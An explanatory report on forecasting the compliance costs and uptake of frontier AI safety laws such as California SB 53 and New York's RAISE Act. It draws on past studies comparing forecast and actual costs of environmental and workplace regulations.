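# How accurate are advance cost and uptake forecasts for new AI safety rules?

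## What a forecast for an AI safety rule contains

Before a safety rule takes effect, someone has usually estimated what it will cost, how many companies it will cover and how many of those will comply. Economists call these advance estimates "ex ante". Once the rule has applied for some time, researchers can measure the same effects and produce an after-the-fact, or "ex post", estimate. This is still an estimate because nobody can observe the same years without the rule. Economists have compared the two kinds of estimate for many older rules in other fields. They have barely begun to do so for advanced AI, because the first American safety law for it has been in force for eleven months.

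These rules apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the largest scale of the day. Most lawmakers identify these companies by the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers general-purpose models that took more than a hundred million billion billion operations to train.

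### The rules at issue

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, with extra duties for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The United States has no federal counterpart beyond a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, but three states have passed their own laws. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three. They share a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and reserve their heavier duties for "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

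| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP; regulators can add smaller ones | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | On the 2024 timetable: duties since 2 August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days. Large developers: publish a safety framework, send quarterly risk summaries | In force since 1 January 2026 |
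| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours. Large developers also register and share the regulator's costs | Registration open; law in force and registration due 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers | Signed July 2026; in force 1 January 2027, with framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

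*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU regime covers more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms than any of the state laws.

A forecast applies to one version of a rule, and the text can change after the forecast is made. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with a memorandum objecting that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*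 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) quotes the objection and describes the amendments that followed in the spring. The replacement text, *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), has a revenue test instead of the spending test and no ban. Cost figures from 2025 are therefore for a version of the RAISE Act that never took effect.

State AI laws may not last in their present form. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft bill in Congress that would override them for three years. A forecast covering several years needs to allow for that possibility.

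### Who writes the figures

An impact assessment is the official document that sets out a proposed rule's expected costs and benefits. US federal agencies write one for each major regulation they propose. The European Commission writes one for its own legislative proposals, often drawing on a contractor's study, and California requires one from state agencies for their larger regulations. A bill in a state legislature usually gets only a fiscal note, which estimates the state's own spending but not what companies will spend. Three of the four rules in the table began as state bills, so there may well be no official estimate of what they cost developers, only figures from other sources.

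An agency wants its rule to survive review, which favours a low cost estimate. Advocates of strict rules also have an incentive to play costs down, while trade groups want a lighter rule or none, which favours a high estimate. This pattern appeared when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed, under President Biden, that companies with very large models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. The bureau expected the paperwork to take 5,000 hours of staff time a year across "between zero and 15 companies". The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association all replied that this was far too low. Rinehart (2025) describes the dispute in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and sides with the trade groups.

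A source with a stake in the answer can still give an accurate number. Companies know best how long their staff take over a task, and official estimators often ask them. Some sources also make forecasts that go against their own interest. Latham & Watkins, a law firm that sells compliance work, told clients already following the California and New York laws that complying in Illinois would require no significant new spending for more than a year. That forecast deserves more weight than the same one from a campaigner for the bill.

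### The basic sum

Nearly every cost forecast comes down to one multiplication:

**total cost = number covered × share that comply × cost for each**

The last term is the unit cost, the cost of compliance for one company, model or system. Rinehart analyzes an assessment that illustrates the calculation for new rules under California's consumer privacy law, including a duty to assess the risks of handling personal data. California commissioned the assessment from economists at Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and California State University. After talking to people in the industry, the economists estimated the first year's work at 120 hours per business. They priced each hour at $56.40, the simple average of the hourly wages of an office assistant, a compliance officer and a lawyer, for a total of $6,768 per business.

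The economists did not know how many businesses the duty would reach. They calculated totals for 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law, which came to $89 million, $177 million and $354 million, and averaged them to about $207 million. They did not include a compliance rate, so in effect they assumed that every business with the duty would carry it out.

Rinehart objects to the averaging, arguing that readers need to see a real upper bound, and also doubts the wage. Rinehart expects small firms to hire consultants, at $148 an hour on one crowdsourced list, and pay $17,760 each. At that rate, the highest count gives a first-year total of about $929 million, more than ten times the economists' lowest figure. Rinehart also questions the 120 hours, and asked three AI chatbots to estimate the first year's work as if they were a company's compliance officer. The estimates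 from Claude and Grok ranged from 400 to 580 hours, and those from ChatGPT from 90 to 250. Rinehart offers these figures as a "gut check", and they can't be more than that, because they are guesses and not records of how long the work takes.

Rinehart also uses the official numbers to give a ten-year cost for the same duty of $4 billion to $7 billion. The official numbers are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, which add up to between $486 million and $765 million over ten years. Discounting later costs would only lower that total. Rinehart's ten-year range for a companion rule on automated decisions is too high by a similar factor, and the most likely explanation for both errors is a misplaced decimal point.

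Frontier AI rules cover far fewer businesses than the privacy law in this example, so a small miscount matters more. A privacy law reaches tens of thousands of businesses, and miscounting a few hundred hardly matters. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected to cover 15 companies at most. Its forecast of 5,000 hours works out to about 333 hours per company if there are 15 companies and 1,000 if there are five.

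### The baseline

A rule's cost is what companies spend with it minus the baseline, which is what they would have spent without it. The baseline for frontier AI is large because the biggest developers were already doing much of what the laws now require. New York's legislature found in the RAISE Act that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as an industry practice. The Act also lets a developer make the required report on each new model through a system card, a technical document that many companies already publish with a release.

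Suppose a rule covers ten developers, eight comply, and each of the eight spends $2 million a year on the required work. The gross cost is $16 million a year. If each of the eight would have spent $1.5 million a year without the rule, the rule adds only $4 million a year. People debating the rule can cite either figure as its cost.

Choosing a baseline takes judgement, for two reasons. First, developers can stop voluntary work. If a developer would have dropped its safety framework in a bad year and the law prevents that, the law causes the later spending and any resulting safety benefit. Second, the three state laws overlap. If California's law already applies, Illinois SB 315 adds little cost beyond the audit. If Congress overrode California's law but not Illinois's, the same Illinois duties would cost nearly the full amount. Adding up separate gross estimates for the three states would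 count one safety framework three times.

### Direct and indirect costs

Direct costs are what a company spends to comply: staff time to write frameworks and reports, tests of the model, outside auditors, and fees. Multiplying a fixed cost per company by the number of companies doesn't work for fees like New York's. The state will divide the running costs of its oversight office pro rata among the large developers, so the office's budget sets the total and the number of developers affects only how it is split. If the office cost $3 million a year (another invented figure), six equal payers would owe $500,000 each and twelve would owe $250,000. A forecaster who lists the office's budget under government costs and the fees under company costs counts the same money twice.

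Indirect costs are effects of a rule that don't appear as expenses. A company may delay a model's release, abandon a product, or keep a training run below the rule's threshold. Research may slow across an industry. Forecasters usually omit these effects or mention them without a figure. The California privacy economists also entered their direct cost estimates into a model of the state's economy. This captures some knock-on effects of the spending, but hardly any of the loss from abandoned products.

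For frontier developers, the omitted cost of delay could outweigh everything else in the estimate. A company at the laws' revenue floor of $500 million a year takes in about $42 million a month, while 333 hours of reporting at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists allowed for a lawyer comes to about $33,500. Even a short delay to an important release could cost far more than the paperwork. But anyone who claims there will be a delay should explain what would cause it. None of the three state laws makes a developer wait for official approval, and a developer may publish its report on a new model on the day of release. Any delay would have to arise inside the company, for instance because its lawyers want another round of tests before approving a public statement.

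Some of the benefits are also unpriced. The laws aim to prevent rare and enormous harms. In the state laws, a "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The laws also produce information that has no market price. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy.

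### Three meanings of uptake

"Uptake" can mean the number of companies that a rule covers, that comply with it, or that submit or sign something, such as an incident report or a voluntary code. Coverage depends on the companies' models and revenue, not on what they do afterwards.

Signing a commitment is weak evidence of complying with it. CSIS counts 20 leading AI companies as signatories of the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but that count alone doesn't show how many kept their promises. New York's office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed their disclosure statements, but the list won't show which others should have filed. A count of incident reports is harder still to interpret, because it depends on how many incidents occur and on how the law defines an incident. Zero reports in a year might mean that there were no incidents or that developers didn't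 report them.

Compliance also varies between duties within a single law, so a single compliance rate is rarely enough. For example, anyone can see that a safety framework is missing from a company's website, but an incident the company doesn't report may never be discovered.

### What follows from a wrong number

Singer and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may lock in ineffective policies and waiting leaves society exposed. Forecast errors push policymakers toward either acting too early or waiting.

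Overestimating a rule's cost can lead legislators to weaken or drop a good rule. Early versions of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation of models. CSIS reports that legislators removed this requirement after "fierce opposition", and that California's legislators added a similar one to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. CSIS does not trace either removal to a particular cost figure, and cost may not have been the main objection. To the extent that legislators acted on a belief that outside scrutiny would be ruinously expensive, Illinois's audits will partly test that belief from 2028, though checking compliance with the law is a narrower job than evaluating a model. If the audits turn out to be cheap, California and New York may have given up a safeguard to avoid a small expense.

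An estimate that is too low lets a costly rule through and can leave the regulator understaffed. Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's oversight office, a deputy director, on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Registration was to open in November and enforcement to begin in January. If there were ten large developers, a hypothetical but plausible number, the office would receive 40 quarterly risk summaries a year, plus any incident reports. This does not prove that the state misjudged the work. The office can recover its costs from the developers, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes a separate enforcement team announced in November. But recruiting people who can read a frontier risk assessment takes time, so a low workload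 forecast delays the start of oversight.

A forecast can get the total cost right and still mislead. Suppose the forecaster expects a rule to cover 20 developers at $1 million each, and it turns out to cover five at $4 million each. The total is $20 million either way, but the regulator has planned for four times as many developers as the rule covers, and each covered developer has budgeted a quarter of what it needs.

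## What past comparisons of forecast and actual costs found

Researchers have checked cost forecasts against later spending for several dozen older rules, most of them on pollution and workplace safety. These results are the closest thing to a track record for anyone forecasting the cost of AI safety rules, but they cover few rules. More than 1,100 major federal rules went through White House review between 1980 and 2005. The Office of Management and Budget's *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005) found 47 rules whose forecasts someone had later checked, and some of those were too small to count as major.

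### The main counts

Most of the comparisons use a definition of accuracy from *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), a paper by three economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. They called an advance estimate accurate if the later cost fell within the agency's stated range or within 25% of its single figure. They asked more than 50 specialists to suggest rules. Some specialists were sure that good evidence existed on a particular rule, but for several of these rules the economists could find no detailed after-the-fact estimate. They ended up with 25 rules, of which 18 came from two federal agencies (the Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, or OSHA), four from California and three from abroad.

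The abstract of the 1999 paper says that agencies overestimated total costs for 12 rules and underestimated them for six. The paper's results also show 12 overestimates of total cost but only two underestimates; six is the number of underestimates of unit cost. The journal version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), covers a larger sample of 28 rules, with total costs overestimated for 14 and underestimated for three. The journal version's counts are the ones to quote, but the 1999 version is still useful because its appendix discusses each rule separately.

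The Office of Management and Budget applied the same 25% test to federal rules only and found a much weaker tendency to overestimate costs. It could compare costs for 40 of its 47 rules, and agencies had overestimated them for 16 and underestimated them for 12. That difference comes from a single study of energy standards for household appliances, which found overestimates in four of six cases. Without those six cases, 12 estimates were too high, 12 were too low and ten were accurate. The EPA's rules split evenly, with six in each group. The two American reviews share 15 rules, so they are not independent.

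Studies from other countries are small. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) summarizes them and argues that a majority of overestimates does not by itself prove bias. MacLeod, Harrington, Morgenstern and colleagues (2006) checked eight British rules. *Ex-post estimates of costs to business of EU environmental legislation* (Oosterhuis, Monier and colleagues, 2006), a report to the European Commission, gives usable figures for five environmental directives. For four of these, the forecast was at least double the later cost.

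| Comparison | Rules | Too high | About right | Too low | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | 28 | 14 | 11, including any without a verdict | 3 | – |
| Office of Management and Budget, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 | – |
| MacLeod and colleagues, UK, 2006 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Oosterhuis and colleagues, EU, 2006 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | – |

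The best performance on record is a Dutch forecast from 1989. A consultant estimated that eight regulations in the Netherlands' first national environmental plan would cost slightly over €12 billion, which was 13% too high. Oosterhuis and colleagues attribute this accuracy to good Dutch statistics. It probably also helped that errors on separate regulations can offset each other in a total, since the forecast was too high for five of the eight regulations, once by a factor of two. Similarly, a 1988 estimate for water pollution rules in Ontario was accurate in total, although the figures for the nine industries varied widely. A frontier AI law covers so few companies that forecasters can't count on errors offsetting each other much.

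Workplace rules seem to be the clearest case of overestimated costs. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) covered eight OSHA rules from 1974 to 1989. According to Simpson, the forecast exceeded the actual cost whenever the office could quantify both, and two of the rules may have saved companies money. But Harrington and colleagues, drawing on the same report, rate OSHA's estimate for ethylene oxide, a sterilizing gas, as accurate, though the actual cost was slightly higher. They also list its estimate for powered platforms, the kind that window cleaners use, as too low.

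*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) was limited to peer-reviewed studies and includes 28, covering 13 EPA rules. Two of the three economists work at the EPA and wrote some of the studies. The economists could assess the EPA's estimates of total cost for only three of the rules. The EPA had probably overestimated two and been about right on the third, but the evidence for each covered only some of the companies, costs or years. Its estimates of unit cost were probably too high for four rules and too low for two. The economists decline to say whether the EPA generally overestimates or underestimates costs.

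A 2014 EPA study of the agency's own rules shows how hard it is to find out what a rule actually cost. The agency picked five rules issued between 1995 and 2005, and its economists tried to reconstruct the cost of each. For one of the rules on pulp and paper mills, capital spending was 55% below the forecast, but the economists had no data on running costs. For locomotives, they relied mainly on one industry expert and concluded that the EPA had probably underestimated the unit cost for some types. Evidence from Californian strawberry farms suggested that replacing the pesticide methyl bromide had probably cost less than forecast. For arsenic in drinking water, they reached no conclusion. If the EPA has this much trouble with its own rules, an outsider trying to reconstruct the cost of New York's RAISE Act in 2030 will struggle unless someone starts collecting the figures now.

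Where the Office of Management and Budget recorded the size of an error, underestimates of cost were off by a factor of 1.3 to 2, and overestimates by a factor of 1.3 to 24. The largest overestimate was for a pesticide restriction affecting strawberries. Few of the errors were close to the 25% threshold.

### How one rule can earn three verdicts

These counts depend on what the researcher chooses to compare. Harrington and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical industry of 100 plants, each emitting 100 units of pollution a day. A new rule would cut each plant's emissions to 25 units a day at a cost of $200,000 per plant. The forecast total is therefore $20 million, or $2,667 for each of the 7,500 units of daily pollution removed. They then consider five possible outcomes.

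| Outcome | Plants | Emissions per plant, before and after | Cost per plant | Total cost | Cost per unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 100 | 100, then 25 | $200,000 | $20 million | $2,667 |
| 1. Compliance is cheaper | 100 | 100, then 25 | $100,000 | $10 million | $1,333 |
| 2. There are more plants | 150 | 100, then 25 | $200,000 | $30 million | $2,667 |
| 3. Plants were cleaner already | 100 | 50, then 25 | $200,000 | $20 million | $8,000 |
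| 4. Plants clean up less | 100 | 100, then 50 | $200,000 | $20 million | $4,000 |
| 5. Several errors at once | 200 | 50, then 25 | $100,000 | $20 million | $4,000 |

Most people who say that a regulator overestimated costs mean outcome 1. In outcome 5, whether the forecast was too high depends on which cost is measured, so an industry lobbyist, a finance ministry and an environmental group could describe it differently and all be correct. The forecast overestimated the cost per plant, which was half what the forecaster expected. It got the total cost exactly right, because there were twice as many plants as expected. It underestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed, because the plants were cleaner to begin with than expected and the spending removed only 5,000 units.

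Reviewers have the same disagreements about real rules. In the 1970s OSHA limited workers' exposure to the fumes from coke ovens, which steelmakers use to turn coal into fuel. Companies spent far less than OSHA had forecast, largely because many did not fully comply. Harrington and colleagues went by the spending and listed the total cost as overestimated. The Office of Management and Budget listed the cost as underestimated, noting that the equipment OSHA wanted had proved unworkable. The two reviews disagreed in the same way about OSHA's limit on lead in smelters.

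Whether a forecast is judged accurate can also depend on which estimate is used. For the phase-out of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, analysts published an estimate in 1986 that was too high and another in 1988 that was roughly right. Harrington and colleagues use the 1986 estimate because it had more influence on the American decision to sign the treaty, while the Office of Management and Budget uses the 1988 one. Anyone who later checks the forecasts for New York's law will likewise have to choose between the bill of June 2025 and the text that replaced it.

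### Unit costs came closer than totals

For the 18 rules in the 1999 appendix, EPA and OSHA tended to overestimate how much cleanup or worker protection would take place, but they were about as likely to underestimate as overestimate the cost per ton cleaned up or worker protected. Their unit cost estimates were too high for six rules, too low for six and accurate for six. Their total cost estimates were too high for ten, too low for two and accurate for four, with two undecided.

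Harrington and colleagues also used their EPA and OSHA cases to test the suspicion that agencies understate the cost of rules they want, and they rejected it. If the agencies made their rules look better than they were, they did so by overstating benefits. The Office of Management and Budget found that benefits were overestimated for 19 rules and underestimated for two.

Forecasts overestimated unit costs for six of the seven rules from California and abroad. Most of those six rules used economic incentives such as tradable permits or road tolls, as did several of the federal rules with overestimated unit costs. Incentives let each company or driver find the cheapest response, which officials can't easily predict. None of the frontier AI laws has tradable permits, so this source of overestimation may not apply to them. But the state laws let developers write their own safety frameworks, which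 makes the developers' spending harder to predict.

For an AI rule, these findings suggest checking the number of covered developers and the expected compliance rate before debating the hourly wage of a compliance officer. However, most of the rules in these samples made companies change equipment, materials or fuel, and forecasts for reporting, auditing and record-keeping duties may be wrong in other ways.

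### Industry's forecasts ran higher still

Only a few researchers have compared companies' forecasts with the regulator's for the same rules. The first comparison, by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett in 1980, covered capital spending under five pollution rules of the 1970s. Industry overestimated spending for four of the five rules, and the EPA did so for three. The EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% below reported spending to 156% above it, and Harrington and colleagues report that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. They also warn that the spending data covered whole sectors and were hard to attribute to any one rule. In 2002 Anderson and Sherwood compared forecast price rises with actual ones for 17 fuel and vehicle standards. Most forecasts were too high, but the EPA's tended to be closer than the manufacturers'.

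The most quoted figures come from Hodges, who reported in 1997 that forecasts had exceeded later costs for all 12 rules in a sample, and were more than double those costs for 11. These were mainly industry's forecasts, but people tend to leave this out when they cite the figures as evidence about government forecasts. Harrington and colleagues add that some of the comparisons in this work compare one forecast with a later one, so they don't measure actual spending.

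Companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate the costs of regulation. *Do Environmental Regulations Cost as Much as We Think They Do?* (Monahan, McFatridge and Whittaker-Cumming, 2018) describes a study of oil companies that faced the EPA's renewable fuel rules. The companies stressed to the regulator that the rules were expensive and economically dangerous, but told shareholders that they were an ordinary cost of business with few ill effects. A forecaster can similarly compare what AI developers, at least those with public filings, tell investors with what they tell legislators.

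But a company can also overestimate its costs in good faith. It has little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way to comply with a rule that may never take effect, so it submits the price of standard equipment instead. Some companies also have a motive to estimate low. The chemical maker DuPont held patents on promising substitutes for CFCs and may have seen the phase-out as a chance to gain market share. An AI developer might be in a similar position if it already does most of what a bill requires and its smaller rivals don't.

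The record gives a reason to expect that the trade groups' figure would be too high, but it doesn't settle the dispute over the Commerce Department's figure of 5,000 hours, which could still have been too low.

### Why the estimates missed

Unforeseen innovation is the usual explanation for overestimates. Officials normally estimate the cost of a method that already exists, partly because they may have to convince a court that companies can comply. Companies can then find something cheaper. In 1986 nobody had a commercial way of making HFC-134a, a refrigerant that doesn't deplete ozone, but by the early 1990s it was in most new American car air conditioners. Plastics makers met OSHA's limit on vinyl chloride for 20% to 25% of the forecast cost, helped by a process that came on the market within a year of the rule. The most unusual case in Harrington and colleagues' paper concerns a limit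 on a toxic chemical in beef. Officials expected farmers to have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers made some simple changes and destroyed only three.

The innovation that regulators hope for doesn't always happen. The new smelting technologies that OSHA hoped for in its lead rule made little progress, and the only American smelter using one went bankrupt. The EPA expected far more fuel from grasses and farm waste than companies produced, so its renewable fuel rules probably cost more than forecast. Delays also make it harder to judge companies' forecasts. Companies that protest and win a postponement have extra years to find cheaper methods, so a low final cost doesn't prove that their first estimate was wrong for the original date.

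In the 13 rules that Fraas and colleagues reviewed, a mistaken baseline was a more common fault, found in eight rules, than the EPA giving too little thought to innovation, found in six. Officials have to forecast how many plants, workers or vehicles a rule will reach and what condition they will be in, and these can change. OSHA overcounted the workers whom its cotton dust rule would affect, and textile companies then modernized to meet foreign competition, which cut the dust anyway. The EPA costed its vehicle inspection programme for 56 million vehicles across the country, but by 1999 only four states had started it. A mistaken baseline can also make a forecast too low. When the EPA costed some hazardous waste rules, it left out items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps because it was unsure whether the rules would apply to them. They did apply, and the agency later estimated that exempting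 them saved $200 million.

Companies that ignore a rule spend nothing on it, so the actual total falls below a forecast that assumed everyone would comply. In four of the 12 overestimates in the 1999 appendix, compliance had differed substantially from what the agency envisaged. Harrington and colleagues note that the benefits shrink along with the cost. Many companies in the lead industry gave workers respirators and better washing facilities instead of the ventilation that OSHA had costed, and in 1994, 16 years after the forecast, exposures were still above the legal limit. Harrington and colleagues also point out that a forecast total can turn out too high because officials set the unit cost too low, since companies may find the real cost unbearable and not comply. A frontier AI law would likewise cost less than forecast if half the developers ignored it.

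Agencies also relax rules after estimating their costs. They often propose a strict rule, expecting to relax parts of it after companies comment. One study of 12 rules found cost-saving changes to every one during drafting. Some changes come days before publication, too late to redo the estimate, so the official figure may be for a stricter rule than the one that takes effect. Harrington and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence of how often this happens, though they thought it fairly strong. The Office of Management and Budget replies that agencies are supposed to update the final assessment.

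Some estimates were meant as upper bounds rather than best guesses. The EPA office that wrote limits on industrial waste water routinely estimated this way, because an estimate that proved too low could weaken the rule in court. Such a figure is fine as an upper bound but wrong as an expected cost, and a reader of a press summary usually can't tell which it is.

Even if officials' first estimates erred in both directions, consultation would remove more of the underestimates, because companies complain loudly about an estimate that is far too low and have no reason to report one that is far too high. OSHA overlooked an important substitute when it estimated the cost of its formaldehyde rule, and Harrington and colleagues think someone would quite likely have caught the mistake if it had made the estimate too low instead of too high. Public works, by contrast, usually cost more than forecast,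 since the agency and its contractors both want the project to go ahead. A forecast of what a state will spend on its own AI oversight office may also be too low, unless the developers who have to fund it watch its budget closely.

The comparisons can't show how much agencies missed by leaving out indirect costs, because the researchers who checked the forecasts mostly left them out too, to compare like with like. An estimate they rated "accurate" is accurate about direct costs. In some models of the whole economy, the long-run cost of environmental regulation is 30% to 50% higher than direct spending, but nobody has tested those models against outcomes.

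### The sulphur dioxide permits

The American market in sulphur dioxide permits is the example that comes up most often in these debates. Congress created it in 1990 to reduce acid rain. Power companies had to hold a permit for each ton they emitted, and could trade permits or save them for later. Before the program began, industry estimates of the cost reached $1,500 a ton. Permits sold for about $75 in 1997 and about $150 by early 1999. People who believe governments exaggerate the cost of regulation have cited the gap ever since.

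The gap between the $1,500 forecast and the $150 permit price is weak evidence for that belief. The forecast came from industry and was the top of the range. The permit price at best reflects the cost of removing one more ton, and companies had paid far more than that to remove some of the earlier tons.

The EPA's forecast of the total cost was fairly accurate. It expected the first phase to cost between $700 million and $1.5 billion a year in 1995 dollars. The studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed put the actual cost at $700 million to $900 million in 1995 and 1996. Permits were cheap even though the total matched the forecast, because power companies had already spent heavily on scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. The companies cut emissions by more than the law required and saved the spare permits, which helped to keep the permit price down.

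The EPA overestimated the unit cost, partly because of innovation. Its analysts assumed that scrubbers would remove 80% to 85% of the sulphur, but the scrubbers typically removed about 95%. Plant operators also learned to burn a mixture with 40% low-sulphur coal in older boilers, where the analysts had expected 5%. Other savings came mostly from outside the program. Railway deregulation made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal east. Together with other outside changes, it would have cut emissions by about two million tons even without a new law. Trading contributed less than economists had hoped because companies mostly moved permits between their own plants rather than trading with one another.

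Harrington and colleagues concluded in 1999 that the EPA had overestimated the total cost of the second phase, which covered more plants under tighter limits. They relied on models because that phase had not yet begun.

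## Whether the record justifies cutting a new estimate

Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argued in 2011 that it would be premature to cut a new cost forecast by a quarter or a half on the grounds that regulators usually overestimate costs. Simpson knew of nobody who had openly proposed such a discount for regulators' own estimates, but thought some commentators were hinting at one. The argument is mostly statistical. A forecaster is biased if their errors average above or below zero. Researchers had instead counted how often forecasts were too high, or averaged the ratio of forecast to outcome, and an unbiased forecaster can appear biased on both measures.

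### An unbiased forecast can be too high most of the time

Both main terms in a cost forecast, the cost per company and the number of companies, are uncertain. In Simpson's simplest example, each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average of their product is ½ × ½ = 0.25. The product is large only when both numbers are large, which is rare, so most products are near zero and a few form a long tail on the right. The chance that the product falls below a value t is t × (1 − ln t). At t = 0.25 this is 0.597, so about 60% of outcomes are below the average. The median is only about 0.19.

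Suppose an AI rule is equally likely to cost each developer any amount from nothing to $2 million, and equally likely to cover any number of developers up to 20. The average cost is $10 million, so a correct forecast of the average will be too high about six times in ten. Cutting the forecast to the median, about $7.5 million, would make it too high only half the time, but a government that budgeted for many such rules this way would end up about a quarter short. A third uncertain factor increases the skew. For example, if the share of developers that comply is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, about 66% of outcomes fall below the average.

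Skewed costs could explain much of the record. Most reviewers rate a forecast as accurate if the later cost falls within 25% of it. In the two-factor example, a forecast that correctly gave the average cost would be rated too high about 50% of the time, too low 32% and accurate 17%. The Office of Management and Budget's count of 16 overestimates and 12 underestimates is no more lopsided than that. Harrington and colleagues' count of 14 overestimates and three underestimates is harder to explain. If 17 forecasts miss in this example, 14 or more of them will be too high about one time in 20, compared with one time in 160 if costs were symmetric. Real bias may therefore have contributed, though the case for it would be weaker if costs were more skewed than in the example.

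Simpson gives two more reasons to expect skew. One comes from a standard economic model in which the cost of cutting pollution depends on a company's profit per unit of emissions. In Simpson's version, that profit varies with roughly the fourth power of the product's price, so even bell-shaped uncertainty about prices and technology produces a skewed distribution of costs, with 59% of outcomes below the average. The other reason is that companies may usually innovate their way to cheap compliance but occasionally fail and face enormous costs, which a correct average has to account for.

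The EPA's renewable fuel rule shows how far costs can exceed a forecast. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reports that the credits fuel companies needed under the rule traded at up to 1,400% above the agency's cost estimate in both 2013 and 2014. Credit prices set an upper limit on the rule's effect on fuel prices, and speculation probably raised them, but the average and median credit prices also implied costs well above the forecast.

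### Averaging ratios exaggerates overestimates

Averaging the ratios of forecast to actual cost can make an unbiased forecaster appear to overestimate. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, so the correct forecast is 100. That forecast is twice the actual cost if the rule costs 50, and two-thirds of it if the rule costs 150. The average of 2 and 0.67 is 1.33, so the forecaster appears to overestimate by a third.

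Dividing the forecast by a small outcome raises the ratio more than dividing it by a large one lowers it, an example of Jensen's inequality. Skew isn't the cause, because the outcomes of 50 and 150 are equally far from the forecast of 100. The ratio has no upper limit as a rule's actual cost approaches zero. Dividing the outcome by the forecast instead solves the problem, because the ratio is then either 0.5 or 1.5, which averages 1.

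The same thing happens with real figures. Simpson collected 18 rules with usable estimates of total cost from before and after they took effect. Across those rules, forecast divided by outcome averages 1.94, which suggests forecasters predicted nearly double the true cost. But outcome divided by forecast averages about 1.1, which suggests the forecasts were slightly too low.

### The regression on 18 rules

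An unbiased forecaster's errors should be unpredictable. If large forecasts were regularly too high, for instance, the forecaster could have used that pattern to make better ones. Simpson therefore fitted a straight line to the 18 rules:

**later cost = a + b × forecast + error**

If the forecasts were unbiased, the intercept, a, would be 0 and the slope, b, would be 1. Simpson estimated a at −0.092 (in billions of dollars), with a standard error of 0.132, and b at 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084. Both estimates are within one standard error of the unbiased values, so Simpson could not reject the hypothesis of no bias. Individual forecasts were still often far off. The ratio of forecast to outcome ranged from 0.207, for a British food hygiene rule that covered butchers' shops, to 11.2, for OSHA's limit on lead, which many companies did not fully meet.

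The test is weak. A 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.77 to 1.13, so the regression could fail to detect costs that average a fifth less than forecast. Simpson warns in the 2014 journal version that failing to reject a hypothesis with limited and noisy data is not a strong argument for accepting it.

It also matters which rules are in the sample. The 28 rules that Harrington and colleagues reviewed yielded only seven with usable totals, and the eight British rules yielded three. The other eight come from the 1989 forecast for the Dutch environmental plan, which was unusually accurate. Adding up Simpson's figures by group gives very different results:

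| Group | Rules | Forecast ($ million) | Later cost ($ million) | Forecast ÷ later cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch environmental plan | 8 | 16,797 | 14,866 | 1.13 |
| US workplace rules (OSHA) | 5 | 1,539 | 387 | 3.98 |
| US sulphur dioxide permits, first phase (EPA) | 1 | 764 | 779 | 0.98 |
| British rules | 3 | 163 | 444 | 0.37 |
| Ontario water pollution rules | 1 | 58 | 51 | 1.14 |
| All | 18 | 19,321 | 16,527 | 1.17 |

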